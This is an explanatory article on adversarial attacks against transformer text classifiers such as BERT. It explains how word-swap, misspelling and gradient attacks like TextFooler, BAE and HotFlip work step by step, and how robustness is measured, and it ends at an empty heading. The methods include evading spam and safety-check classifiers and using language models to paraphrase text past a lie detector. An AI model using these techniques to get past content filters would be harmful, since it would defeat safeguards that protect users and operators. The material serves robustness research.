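# Adversarial robustness of transformer text classifiers: attacks, adversarial training and the limits of reported gains

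## What is an adversarial example for a text classifier, and how is robustness measured?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" for a film review, "spam" for an email or "sports" for a news story. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation and the classifier under attack the victim model. A classifier is robust to the extent that it keeps assigning the correct labels when people alter texts in this way.

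*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that differs from the original text by one letter. The original is a one-line review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Changing "film" to "films" flips the classifier's prediction of the review's sentiment, though no human reader would think the reviewer's opinion had changed. The classifier was BERT, a language model from Google, trained further on film reviews.

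Small classifiers of this kind remain in use alongside large language models. Roitman's (2026) handbook for practitioners, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives spam flagging and safety checks on generated text as typical jobs for them. By Roitman's rough figures, a specialised model can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model typically takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. In some of these jobs, especially spam filtering, some people have a reason to want the classifier to be wrong.

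### From words to a label

BERT is a transformer, a neural network that computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of a text and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of the other pieces. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) first pre-trained it, mainly by having it guess hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on labelled examples of one task.

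To classify a text, BERT first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It also adds an extra token, which corresponds to no word, at the front. Each token is represented by the sum of three vectors: an embedding of the token itself, a vector for its position, and a vector that marks whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. In the smaller version of BERT, these vectors then pass through twelve layers. The extra token's final vector $h$, 768 numbers long, serves as a summary of the whole text.

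For fine-tuning, the developer adds a single layer that turns this summary into one raw score per label, the logit. The logit for label $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot h$, where $w_k$ is a list of 768 weights belonging to that label. (Roitman's version of the formula adds a constant for each label.) A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

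Training raises the probability of the correct label $y$ by lowering $-\log p_y$. With two labels, the new layer has only 1,536 weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts the 110 million pre-trained parameters.

Suppose that the logits for a review are 2.0 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive". The softmax gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Replacing one word changes the embedding at that position, and the layers carry the change into the vectors of all the other tokens and into the summary vector. If the logits become 1.1 and 1.3, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55 and the label flips, though neither logit moved by as much as one. The label depends only on which logit is larger, so the probabilities are much more useful to an attacker, because they show whether a change that did not flip the label still brought it closer to flipping.

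### Goal and constraints

Morris and colleagues define an attack as a search for a text that meets a goal and obeys a set of rules. Let $F$ be the classifier, $x$ a text that it labels correctly, and $x_{adv}$ the altered text. The goal function $G(F, x_{adv})$ is true when the classifier's output is what the attacker wants. Each constraint $C_i(x, x_{adv})$ is true when the alteration obeys rule $i$. The attack succeeds on $x$ if it finds an $x_{adv}$ for which

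$$G(F, x_{adv}) \;\text{ and }\; C_1(x, x_{adv}) \;\text{ and } \dots \text{ and }\; C_n(x, x_{adv})$$

all hold. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, so the goal is $F(x_{adv}) \neq y$. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one label $t$ in particular, and the goal is $F(x_{adv}) = t$. The distinction disappears when there are only two labels.

Without constraints the definition would be worthless, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing a bad review with a good one. Morris and colleagues sort the usual constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line about comparing someone to a summer's day:

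- **Semantics:** the meaning must survive, which rules out "a winter's day".
- **Grammaticality:** the change must not introduce errors, which rules out "Shall I compares thee".
- **Overlap:** the characters must stay mostly the same, which rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's".
- **Non-suspicion:** a reader must not notice any tampering, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee".

Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get an essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but an attacker distributing an illegal PDF may not care whether readers, who want the file anyway, notice the tampering. Preserving a text's meaning also does not guarantee that its correct label stays the same. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

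An attack program needs constraints that a computer can check, usually a minimum similarity, $\mathrm{Sim}(x, x_{adv}) \geq \epsilon$. TextFooler, a widely used word-swapping attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), computes this similarity by turning both texts into vectors with a separate model and taking the cosine of the angle between them. Whether a high cosine means that a human reader would find the same meaning in both texts is disputed. In addition to a goal and constraints, an attack in *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework that many later experiments use, has a transformation, which proposes changes, and a search method, which queries the victim model and selects among them.

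### Why text is harder to perturb than images

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker can alter every pixel by an amount too small to see. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest, and takes small steps in that direction. Neither invisible changes nor small gradient steps carry over neatly to text.

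Because words are discrete, an attacker can't change one by an arbitrarily small amount to increase the classifier's error. The attacker can compute a gradient for the embedding of "film", but a step along it will almost always land on a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker therefore has to choose among whole replacement words, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the text. A 44-word news item with 50 candidate substitutes for each word has $51^{44}$ possible versions, or about $10^{75}$, which is too many for any attack to try.

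Morris and colleagues point out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, since a reader who compares "film" with "films" can see the difference. Image researchers can often just limit the size of the perturbation, but text researchers have to decide which visible changes are harmless. Much of the disagreement over how robust text classifiers are comes from that decision.

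### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The newest version, a draft titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its keywords include evasion, the class of attacks to which adversarial examples belong. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions on its own.

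In an earlier edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define an evasion attack on a classifier or other predictive model as one that modifies the model's inputs after deployment to change its predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before deployment. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model and need not cause any errors. Evasion attacks on text classifiers are older than transformers, and Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on spam filters back to 2004.

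In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. Few outsiders ever have this access, but researchers study white-box attacks because they test a model against something like the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues also classify adaptive attacks, those designed with knowledge of the defence they face, as white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. The attack is score-based if the outputs include probabilities or logits. If the model returns only a label, the attack is decision-based, and the attacker loses the running feedback described above. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters.

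TextFooler is a score-based black-box attack. Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing of the model's architecture, parameters or training data but receives a confidence score with every prediction. This assumption suits a public service that reports its confidence better than an email filter, where a sender learns at best whether the message arrived. Without such scores, an attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and send the resulting texts to the real target, where they may also work. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used such a substitute to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

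### The recurring datasets

Most experiments use the same few public datasets. The sizes, lengths and accuracies below come from Jin and colleagues, and the accuracies are for a fine-tuned BERT on unaltered test texts.

| Dataset | Task | Training / test texts | Average length (words) | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News items: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 120,000 / 7,600 | 43 | 94.6% |
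| IMDB | Long film reviews: positive or negative | 25,000 / 25,000 | 215 | 92.2% |
| Yelp | Reviews: positive (4 or 5 stars) or negative (1 or 2) | 560,000 / 38,000 | 152 | 96.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (MR) | One-sentence film reviews: positive or negative | 9,000 / 1,000 | 20 | 85.8% |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs from image captions: does the second follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | 570,000 / 3,000 | 8 | 90.7% |
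| MNLI (MultiNLI) | The same question, for pairs from speech, fiction and government reports | 433,000 / 10,000 | 11 | about 84% |

Text length matters because a long review gives an attacker many more places to make a change than a single sentence does.

### The four measures

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares defences against word-swapping attacks using four measures that have become standard. The classifier labels $n$ of $N$ test texts correctly before the attack, and the attack turns $s$ of those $n$ into errors.

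- Clean accuracy, $A = n/N$, is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly.
- Attack success rate, $S = s/n$, is the share of those correctly labelled texts that the attack turns into errors.
- Accuracy under attack, $U = (n - s)/N$, is the share of all texts that the classifier still labels correctly once the attack has tried each one.
- The number of queries is how often, on average, the attack calls the victim model for each text.

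The first three are related by $U = A(1 - S)$, so any two determine the third, which makes it easy to check a published table. Li and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.5% and an attack success rate of 79.6% for an undefended BERT attacked with TextFooler on AG News. Those figures imply an accuracy under attack of $94.5 \times 0.204$, or about 19.3%, compared with the 19.1% they report.

Sampling can explain the small gap. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and everything else on 1,000 texts drawn at random. If BERT labelled about 936 of those texts correctly before the attack, and the attack flipped 745, then 191 remain, which matches both reported figures. The difference between 93.6% clean accuracy in the sample and 94.5% overall is well within chance variation for 1,000 texts. Jin and colleagues report both numbers for their own BERT and found similar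 differences, with 94.6% on the full AG News test set and 94.2% on their sample, and 92.2% and 90.9% on IMDB.

Li and colleagues describe the success rate as successes divided by "all texts attempted", which leaves unclear whether texts that BERT had already got wrong are included. If they were, the AG News rate would be about 75%, the difference between 94.5 and 19.1. The reported 79.6% fits only if those texts were left out. Success rates from different papers are comparable only if their denominators match.

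A low attack success rate can also make a classifier look more robust than it is, if the classifier was less accurate to start with. Li and colleagues tested two defended versions of BERT on AG News, trained with methods called DNE and ASCC. TextFooler succeeded slightly less often against ASCC (69.6% against 69.8%), but ASCC also had lower accuracy under attack (28.2% against 28.7%) because it labelled fewer texts correctly before the attack. These differences are too small to rank the two methods, but their order depends on which measure is used. It is safer to compare classifiers by accuracy under attack, read alongside clean accuracy.

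The number of queries an attack sends to the classifier measures the attacker's effort. In tests by Li and colleagues, TextFooler needed 317 queries per text on AG News and 488 on the longer IMDB reviews. A higher count helps the defender if each query costs money or risks detection, but matters little if the attacker can run their own copy of the model.

These numbers depend on the attack and the test setup as well as the classifier. Li and colleagues let their attacks choose from at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. Jin and colleagues set no limit on changed words and, as expected, reduced BERT's accuracy further on AG News, to 12.5% against 19.1% for Li and colleagues. On IMDB, however, Li and colleagues reduced it further despite their tighter limit, to 10.3% against 13.6%. The two groups fine-tuned their own copies of BERT and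 drew their own samples, so a gap of a few points between papers is weak evidence about either model.

Accuracy under attack can understate or overstate a classifier's robustness, even within a single paper. If the constraints let through texts whose meaning has changed, some of the counted errors are correct answers to a different text, and the classifier looks more fragile than it is. When an attack fails on a text, it shows only that this particular search found nothing among the few hundred versions it tried, and another search might succeed. For a given set of constraints, the measured figure is therefore an upper limit on how many texts would survive the best possible attack, and a weak search makes any classifier look robust.

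## How do attacks find word and character changes that flip a prediction?

Most published attacks on text classifiers reuse the same few parts, so the TextAttack framework can describe each one by its goal function, constraints, transformation and search method. The goal function checks whether an attack has succeeded and scores each altered text. The search method uses these scores to find which changes help. In an untargeted attack, the score is based on the probability of the correct label, and the search looks for changes that lower that probability. TextAttack offered 16 attacks from the literature, called recipes, in 2020, and its current documentation lists 24. Many differ from one another in only one or two components.

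### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler's goal is to make the classifier output any wrong label. Its transformation replaces a word with a near neighbour, and its constraints cover word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity. Its greedy search takes the best change available at each step and never undoes one.

The attack begins by ranking the words. It queries the classifier with the original text $X$ and then with one shortened version for each word, with that word deleted. The importance of word $w_i$ is the amount by which its deletion lowers the probability of the correct label $Y$:

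$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score, which moves it up the ranking. They then remove stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Starting with the most important word, TextFooler then does the following for each word in turn:

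1. It collects up to 50 words whose embeddings are closest to the original word's, provided that the cosine similarity is above 0.7.
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the sentences before and after, using Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. It drops candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.
4. It queries the classifier with each surviving version. If any of them get a wrong label, it returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, and moves on to the next word.

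The choice of embeddings in step 1 matters because ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as "worst" and "better" do. TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted in 2016 so that a word's neighbours are more likely to be synonyms.

In both the pseudocode of Jin and colleagues and TextAttack's recipe, step 3 compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not with the original. After several word replacements, the text can therefore drift further from the original than the threshold suggests.

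### A worked example

In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels the nine-word review "A dull plot and wooden acting ruin this film" as negative. The candidates and numbers below are also invented.

| Stage | What the attack tries | Probability of "negative" | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The full review | 0.93 | 1 |
| Ranking | Delete "A", "dull", "plot", "and", "wooden", "acting", "ruin", "this", "film" | 0.93, 0.71, 0.91, 0.93, 0.84, 0.92, 0.78, 0.92, 0.90 | 10 |
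| Replace "dull" | "boring", "tedious", "lacklustre", "bland", "drab" | 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.81, 0.69 | 15 |
| Replace "ruin" | "destroy", "wreck", "spoil" | 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 | 18 |
| Replace "wooden" | "stiff", "rigid" | 0.46, 0.38 | 20 |

"Dull" has the highest importance, 0.93 − 0.71 = 0.22, followed by "ruin" with 0.15 and "wooden" with 0.09. None of the five substitutes for "dull" brings the probability below one half, so the attack replaces it with "drab" and continues. It then replaces "ruin" with "spoil". Both substitutes for "wooden" flip the label. The attack chooses "stiff", even though "rigid" lowers the probability further, because the sentence encoder gives the version with "stiff" a similarity of 0.96 and the version with "rigid" 0.94. The result is "A drab plot and stiff acting spoil this film", which the classifier labels positive.

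The attack needed 20 queries, ten of them to test replacements. Counting the original words as options, these three positions alone allow 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 versions of the review, and every further word multiplies that number. The shortcut can miss a combination that works better, because the attack chooses "drab" before it chooses a replacement for "ruin". The attack also changed three of the nine words, so it would have failed under the 30% limit that some experiments in the previous section used on news items.

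Real query counts are usually higher because more candidates pass the filters. Jin and colleagues needed 60 queries on average for SNLI, where the attacked sentence has about eight words.

### What TextFooler did to BERT

In 2019 Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 test texts from each of seven datasets. For the two inference datasets, the attack changed only the second sentence of each pair.

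| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news articles | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

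(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for Yelp, 95.6% and 6.8%.) BERT was more robust than the older networks in the same experiment. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to zero after changes to only 3.5% of the words.

Ranking the words is essential to the attack. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead, changing the same share of them, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes rather than 11.5%. On AG News it kept 80.8%. Ranking also takes fairly few queries. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so at one query per word, ranking accounts for about a fifth of the 1,134 queries, and testing replacements accounts for the rest.

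Removing the sentence check lowered accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes further, to 6.2%, and reduced the number of queries from 166 to 131, but the substitutes got worse. In "like a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was used and with "mise" when it was not.

TextAttack's developers later reran TextFooler on their own copies of BERT. The attack's success rate was 79.5% on AG News, compared with 86.7% in the original paper, and 100% on IMDB, compared with 85.0%. They tested only 100 IMDB reviews, and their recipe set the minimum cosine similarity for neighbours at 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.7.

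### Other sources of replacement words

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes its candidate words from WordNet, a large hand-made dictionary of synonyms. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, also swap names of people, places and organisations. They replace each name with the most frequent name of the same type among those that never occur in texts with the correct label. This is questionable for topic classification, because a name can be real evidence of the topic. TextAttack's PWWS recipe includes only the synonym swaps.

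PWWS also orders its changes differently. TextFooler ranks words by what happens when they disappear, which need not match what happens when a particular synonym takes their place. PWWS first finds the best synonym $w_i^*$ for every word and records the drop in the correct label's probability, $\Delta P_i^*$. It also measures the word's saliency $S_i$, the drop that results from replacing the word with an "unknown" token. It then makes the changes in descending order of

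$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

until the label flips. On a convolutional network trained on IMDB, ordering by saliency alone reduced accuracy to 9.64% and replaced 14.38% of the words. The combined score reduced it to 5.50% and replaced only 3.81%. Ren and colleagues tested no transformers, and PWWS has no similarity threshold at all. In one of their examples, a reviewer who calls a film "funny as hell" ends up calling it "laughable as hell".

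A dictionary or a table of embeddings gives the same neighbours for a word wherever it occurs. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses the example "The restaurant service was poor", where "broke" is a synonym of "poor" but has the wrong meaning for the sentence. Two attacks published in April 2020 find replacements that fit the context by using BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words from the words around them.

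BAE replaces the word with a mask token and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions for it. A predicted word can fit the sentence but reverse its meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "the food was good", so BAE filters the predictions by part of speech and sentence similarity. It can also insert a new word next to an existing one. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of Garg and Ramakrishnan's BERT from 85.3% to 30.7%, while BAE with replacement alone reduced it to 44.1%. When BAE could both replace a word and insert another beside it, accuracy fell to 19.2%. Insertions therefore explain most of BAE's strength against BERT, rather than the better-fitting replacements. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words proposed by BERT have little effect on a classifier that is itself a fine-tuned BERT.

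*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) feeds BERT the text without hiding any words and takes its most likely predictions at each position as candidate replacements. Leaving the original word visible keeps the predictions closer to it, whereas with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would rate "dog" as just as plausible. One pass through BERT also supplies candidates for the whole text, while BAE needs a new pass for every word it hides. If BERT's vocabulary contains a word only in fragments, BERT-ATTACK combines predictions for the fragments and keeps the combinations that BERT scores as most fluent. For sentiment tasks, it uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms.

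BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 10.6%, compared with 12.5% for TextFooler. It also changed fewer words (15.4% against 22.0%) and used fewer queries (213 against 357). On IMDB, it took 16 seconds per review, while TextFooler took 42. TextFooler did better on the short second sentences of SNLI, reducing accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack. Li, Ma and colleagues expect replacements based on context to make less sense in very short texts, which provide little context.

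### Searching with a population

The attacks above each build up a single altered text. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, instead use a genetic algorithm to improve a population of 60 altered texts over up to 20 generations.

Each text in the first generation is the original with one word replaced. The algorithm picks the word at random, favouring words with many neighbours, and finds its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. It uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, then chooses among them using the classifier's output. In later generations, the algorithm draws pairs of parents, favouring texts closest to being given the wrong label. It creates a child by taking the word at each position from either parent at random, which can combine useful changes from both. It then replaces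 one more word in the child. The best text of each generation survives unchanged.

Against an LSTM, an older type of network, the attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that used the same replacements without a population succeeded on 52%. This comparison overstates the benefit of the population, because the greedy version chose words at random instead of ranking them by importance as TextFooler does.

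Li, Ma and colleagues later compared the two attacks on BERT. The genetic attack reduced accuracy on AG News to 51%, while TextFooler reduced it to 12.5%. The genetic attack also used 3,495 queries per text, about ten times as many as TextFooler, and took 43 minutes per review on IMDB. Its weaker result is at least partly due to its constraints. Alzantot and colleagues allow only eight neighbours per word, compared with 50 for TextFooler, and let the attack change at most 20% of a review.

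### Misspellings

An attacker can also misspell a word instead of replacing it. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which scores the words of a text by their influence on the prediction and then edits characters in the highest-ranked ones. It can insert, delete or substitute a character, or swap two adjacent characters. Across eight datasets, it lowered accuracy by an average of 68% for a network that reads whole words and 48% for one that reads characters.

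Networks that read whole words have a fixed vocabulary and represent every word outside it by the same "unknown" vector. A single typo in "terrible" therefore replaces the word with that vector, though most people can still read it easily. BERT instead splits an unfamiliar word into fragments, but the fragments of a misspelled word may have little to do with its meaning. In the TextAttack tests, the character-level attack DeepWordBug succeeded against BERT on 78.2% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences and 60.7% of AG News items.

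TextBugger mixes misspellings with synonyms. For each important word, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, generate five versions, which they call bugs:

- a space inside the word ("f oolish")
- a missing letter ("folish")
- two letters in the wrong order ("fooilsh")
- a lookalike or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish")
- a near neighbour in an embedding space ("silly")

The attack keeps whichever bug lowers the classifier's confidence most. To save queries on long texts, it first runs the classifier on each sentence separately, discards sentences whose label differs from the whole text's, and starts with the one classified most confidently. Li, Ji and colleagues report a 100% success rate on IMDB reviews against Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial text services.

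A spell-checker can undo many of these changes, but it is less clear that it would help against Bad Characters, a 2021 attack that TextAttack now includes. This attack inserts invisible characters, replaces letters with lookalikes, or uses control characters that change the order in which text appears on screen. Unlike other changes to text, these may not be visible to a reader.

### Using gradients

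All these searches use most of their queries to find replacements that work. An attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) does this by treating a swap as a direction in input space.

Represent the word at position $i$ by a vector $x_i$ with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, a one for the word that is present and zeros elsewhere. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ subtracts one from the entry for $a$ and adds one to the entry for $b$. If $J$ is the classifier's loss, the quantity that training lowers, then to a first approximation the swap changes it by

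$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the two words and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The second form follows because multiplying $x_i$ by the table of embeddings just picks out one row. With invented two-number embeddings, if $g_i = (0.4, -0.2)$ and $e_b - e_a = (0.5, -1.0)$, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

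Computing $g_i$ for all positions takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. After that, scoring a swap needs only a dot product. A small step along the gradient almost never lands on a real word, as noted in the previous section, so HotFlip uses the gradient only to rank real words.

HotFlip's gradient-based estimate of a swap's effect is linear, so it can be inaccurate when replacing a word moves the embedding far. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradients after each change. It uses beam search, keeping the $b$ most promising altered texts at each step. Making $r$ changes to a text of length $L$ with a vocabulary of $|V|$ words takes on the order of $br$ passes, while measuring every swap exactly would take $brL|V|$. For two changes to a 20-word text, with a beam of 10 and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is 20 passes instead of 12 million.

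Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a character-level network, using texts from AG News. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a world news item made the network label it science and technology with 95% confidence. The attack fooled the network on more than 90% of texts, counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had much less success changing whole words than characters. They allowed at most two changes per review, and each new word had to be the same part of speech as the original and have a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. These constraints can rule out the best swap, and the attack found adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

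Gradients can also replace TextFooler's deletion queries. A2T, a 2021 attack tuned for use in adversarial training, ranks all the words by gradient. Other researchers have used gradients to find universal triggers, short phrases that cause errors when added to almost any text.

### How strict each attack is

The table below gives the settings in TextAttack's recipes, with the original paper's value where it differs. The recipes measure sentence similarity on two scales, so the third column converts each threshold into the largest angle allowed between the two sentence vectors, with smaller angles being stricter.

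| Attack | Source of candidates | Sentence similarity | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted embeddings | Angular, 0.841 (29°) | Word cosine 0.5 (paper: 0.7); same part of speech |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms (paper: also names) | None | None on similarity |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions by BERT, word visible | Cosine, 0.2 (78°) | At most 40% of words |
| BAE | 50 predictions by BERT, word hidden | Cosine, 0.936 (21°); paper: 0.8 (37°) | Same part of speech |
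| Genetic attack | 8 nearest counter-fitted embeddings | None | Word distance 0.5; at most 20% of words; language model |
| DeepWordBug | Character edits | None | At most 30 character edits |
| TextBugger | Character edits; 5 nearest embeddings | Angular, 0.8 (36°) | None on similarity |
| HotFlip (words) | Whole vocabulary, ranked by gradient | None | Word cosine 0.8; same part of speech; at most 2 words |

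Some of these limits restrict very little. An angle of 78° is close to the 90° between unrelated vectors. DeepWordBug's recipe changes each word at most once, so a limit of 30 character edits will almost never matter in a 20-word sentence. TextFooler and BAE compare windows of 15 words, which makes their check stricter on long texts, because one changed word barely moves the vector for a whole long review. But their recipes skip the check for texts shorter than the window, including the nine-word review in the worked example.

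These differences make it risky to rank attacks by success rate. Against BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, TextAttack's developers measured success rates of 88.7% for TextFooler, 61.5% for BAE and 40.7% for a faster version of the genetic attack. BAE has the tightest sentence check of the three, and the faster genetic attack has a stricter language filter than the original. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing attack recipes directly, since a higher success rate may only reflect looser constraints.

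### What researchers use now

Most of these attacks date from 2017 to 2020, and researchers still rely on them. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its method with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, and explains that TextAttack offered little support for attacks newer than 2021. (The current documentation includes one from 2023.) Using the same attacks also makes results easier to compare. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses the genetic attack, PWWS, TextFooler and a particle swarm attack, which is another kind of population search. For BERT, it adopts TextFooler's default settings so that its results can be compared with earlier ones.

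Even so, success rates may not be comparable across papers. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) also uses TextFooler but divides the number of successes by the size of the whole test set, which gives lower success rates than the standard definition.

Word substitution remains the usual choice in 2026. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which detects adversarial texts, uses TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a version of TextFooler with tighter constraints. It leaves out character attacks because spell-checkers often catch them, and sentence-level attacks because they have low success rates and poor similarity to the original. *WADBERT* (2026) applies TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and A2T to a classifier of malicious web requests, and TextFooler had the lowest success rate. Synonym substitution is poorly suited to web requests, and the paper acknowledges that its similarity scores don't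 guarantee that an altered request is still valid or harmful.

Some newer attacks improve the search or need less information. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) still uses the classifier's probabilities to search for word changes, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) returns to evolutionary search. An attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) doesn't need probabilities, which makes it suitable for attacking spam filters. It replaces words at random positions, up to 30% of the text, until the label flips. It then restores the original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong, and finally runs a genetic algorithm.

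Some attacks go further and rewrite whole sentences. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla classifiers, includes attacks that paraphrase a sentence or translate it into another language and back. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three large language models tried to fool a classifier that judges whether a statement is a lie. Each model received the statement with the classifier's prediction and confidence, and had to paraphrase the statement so that the prediction changed. It could try up to ten times, and every new prompt included the earlier attempts and the classifier's responses.

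This is still a score-based black-box attack, but the language model now handles both the transformation and the search. Ten attempts is far fewer than the 166 queries TextFooler makes for a one-sentence review. A paraphrase can also reorder clauses or change the tone, which no sequence of synonyms can do. But limiting the share of changed words makes little sense when the whole sentence is new, so the attacker needs another way to check that the meaning is preserved.

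Large language models are also becoming targets of these attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several language models together to produce adversarial texts against zero-shot classifiers, which are large language models that label text by following an instruction, without training on the task. Such a classifier answers in words, which a program then matches to a label, so attacks like TextFooler have no score to guide their search unless the provider also reveals the model's probabilities.

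## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

An attack can count as successful even when it has changed a text's meaning and the classifier has labelled the new text correctly. In an example from *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), an evolutionary attack called IGA changed the review "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. Since 2020, several research groups have argued that texts like this account for much of the success of word-swapping attacks.

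### What readers make of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues tested how well TextFooler and the genetic attack meet three of the four kinds of constraint described earlier: meaning, grammar and non-suspicion. A program can check the fourth, overlap, directly. To test meaning, they took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and showed ten crowd workers each original next to its altered version. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserve the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose.

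The wording of the question affects how people rate the altered texts. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and people tend to call two long texts similar if they differ in only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some of these errors are rare in human writing. The checker found "a" before a plural word 294 times in the altered texts, as in "a grates, lanky flick", and 20 times in the originals. In a separate test, workers read a mix of original film reviews and TextFooler's versions and judged which ones a computer had altered. They identified 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%.

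### TextFooler with stricter constraints

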